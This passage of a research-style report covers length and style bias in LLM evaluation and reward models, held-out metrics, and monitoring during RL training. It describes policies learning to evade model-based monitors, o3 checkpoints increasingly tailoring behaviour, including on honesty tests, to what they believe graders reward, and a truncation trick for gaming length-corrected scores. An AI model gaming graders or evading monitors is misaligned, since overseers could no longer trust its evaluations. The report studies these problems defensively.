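Before the correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether it was asked to be concise or detailed. After the correction, it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with 38 models the improvement could be chance ($p = 0.07$). Open models trained with RLHF lost the most, which is consistent with their developers having exploited the old bias.

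Asking for detail still raised some models' scores. Claude 2.1 scored 18.2% when told to be concise and 30.3% when told to be detailed, a gap of 12 points, down from 15 before the correction. Some of the remaining gap may be fair, because a detailed answer can be more useful.

The correction also created a new weakness. If a developer cuts a model's bad answers to a few characters, the regression can attribute the losses to length and predict that longer answers would have won. GPT-4's answers, altered this way, scored 3.7% under the old method but 25.9% under a simple version of the new one. Dubois and colleagues added a term that limits the length effect, which lowered the score to 12.2%. Unaltered answers from various versions of GPT-4 scored 30% to 38%, so only the developer of a much weaker model would have a reason to use the trick.

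Chatbot Arena made a similar change to its ranking by adding answer length and counts of headers, bold text and lists to the regression that turns people's votes into scores (LMSYS, *Does style matter?*, 2024). Length had by far the largest effect, about eight times that of lists. With all four features included, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

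LMSYS warns that its analysis is observational. If working through a problem makes an answer both longer and better, style control can lower the model's score for a real improvement. It also adjusts only for the features on its list. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) added emojis and sentiment to that list after newer models became more emotionally expressive. A developer who wanted a higher rank would have had more to gain from features that style control did not adjust for, but style control may not have caused the change, since users might have rewarded warmth anyway.

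If the judge used to choose models measures the wrong thing, adjusting for style will not fix that. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that language-model judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

### A brevity instruction in Claude Code

A developer can also reduce response length with an instruction, without training. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case from April 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 was wordier than its predecessor, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding tool. The line limited the model to 25 words between tool calls (actions such as editing a file) and 100 words in its final response, unless the task required more detail.

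Anthropic released the instruction on April 16 after several weeks of internal testing, in which its evaluations showed no regression. While investigating user complaints, it ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

The users' complaints can't show how much harm the instruction did, because two other changes had also made Claude Code worse since March. The 3% drop is better evidence. Anthropic says the model's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems, so the extra length may have been useful here. Judged by length alone, the instruction would have looked like a success. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the system prompt and to release risky changes gradually.

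### Keeping some measures out of training

A developer can avoid much of this by penalizing some statistics and holding out others. Held-out statistics are kept out of the reward and out of decisions about which runs and checkpoints to keep, so they can serve as a test that the model wasn't directly optimized to pass.

The case for holding out a detector is stronger when the detector is itself a model, because training against it can teach a policy to evade it. However, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that better-designed interventions reduce this problem.

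Holding a test out of training may not be enough if the policy behaves differently when it thinks someone is grading it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described graders who rewarded a particular coding style and company leaders who preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The difference between the copies' code shows how much the model follows what it believes graders reward.

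This difference grew across successive checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. In honesty tests, the late checkpoint's behavior also depended much more than the early one's on what it believed graders rewarded. A good score on an obvious test is therefore weaker evidence late in training. Measuring a statistic on ordinary outputs, which don't look like a test, should be safer than measuring it on familiar evaluation questions.

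### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty is the closest thing to a test of held-out statistics. Three of the five measures they kept out of the reward got worse, so holding out statistics did reveal the decline. But a developer who had held out only multiple-choice accuracy and the rate of giving in to users would have missed it. They recommend checking length, confidence and sycophancy on the trained policy's own answers, with at least two different starting policies. Even then, these checks can rule out new biases only in the features they measure.

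Another option, which none of these studies tests, is to rotate the statistics, for example by choosing checkpoints with a random half of them and checking the choice with the other half. This seems sensible for choosing checkpoints, because a lucky value on one half is unlikely to repeat on the other. It's less promising for penalties, because a policy that has learned to keep its answers short may continue to do so after the penalty moves to another statistic. Length would then remain a poor warning sign even while it was held out.

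If the reward has to include a length penalty, a developer can measure the pressure on length instead of tracking length itself, by calculating the covariance between length and the unpenalized reward across several answers to the same prompt. Methods such as GRPO already compute both quantities for each answer. In the two-feature example, this covariance stays at 1 for the whole run even though length doesn't change, so it would show that the reward model still gives longer answers higher scores. It would not reveal the growing flaw, and nobody appears to have tested it as an early warning.

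People who read a random sample of answers can find flaws that nobody named in advance. If a flaw appears in 2% of answers, a person who reads 150 of them at random has a 95% chance of seeing it. If it appears in 3 out of 10,000, the same chance requires reading about 10,000 answers. The sample has to be random because reading only answers that an alarm flagged will never show what the alarm misses. The human ratings in the *ODIN* study show that a few students can compare finished policies, but none of these studies tests random reading as a backup for alarms during training.

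Readers of the model's outputs also have to recognize the flaw. Wen and colleagues' judges approved more wrong answers after the model's training than before, even though they checked carefully. Questions with known answers can reveal some of the errors that readers miss, if the developer doesn't also use those questions to choose the checkpoint.
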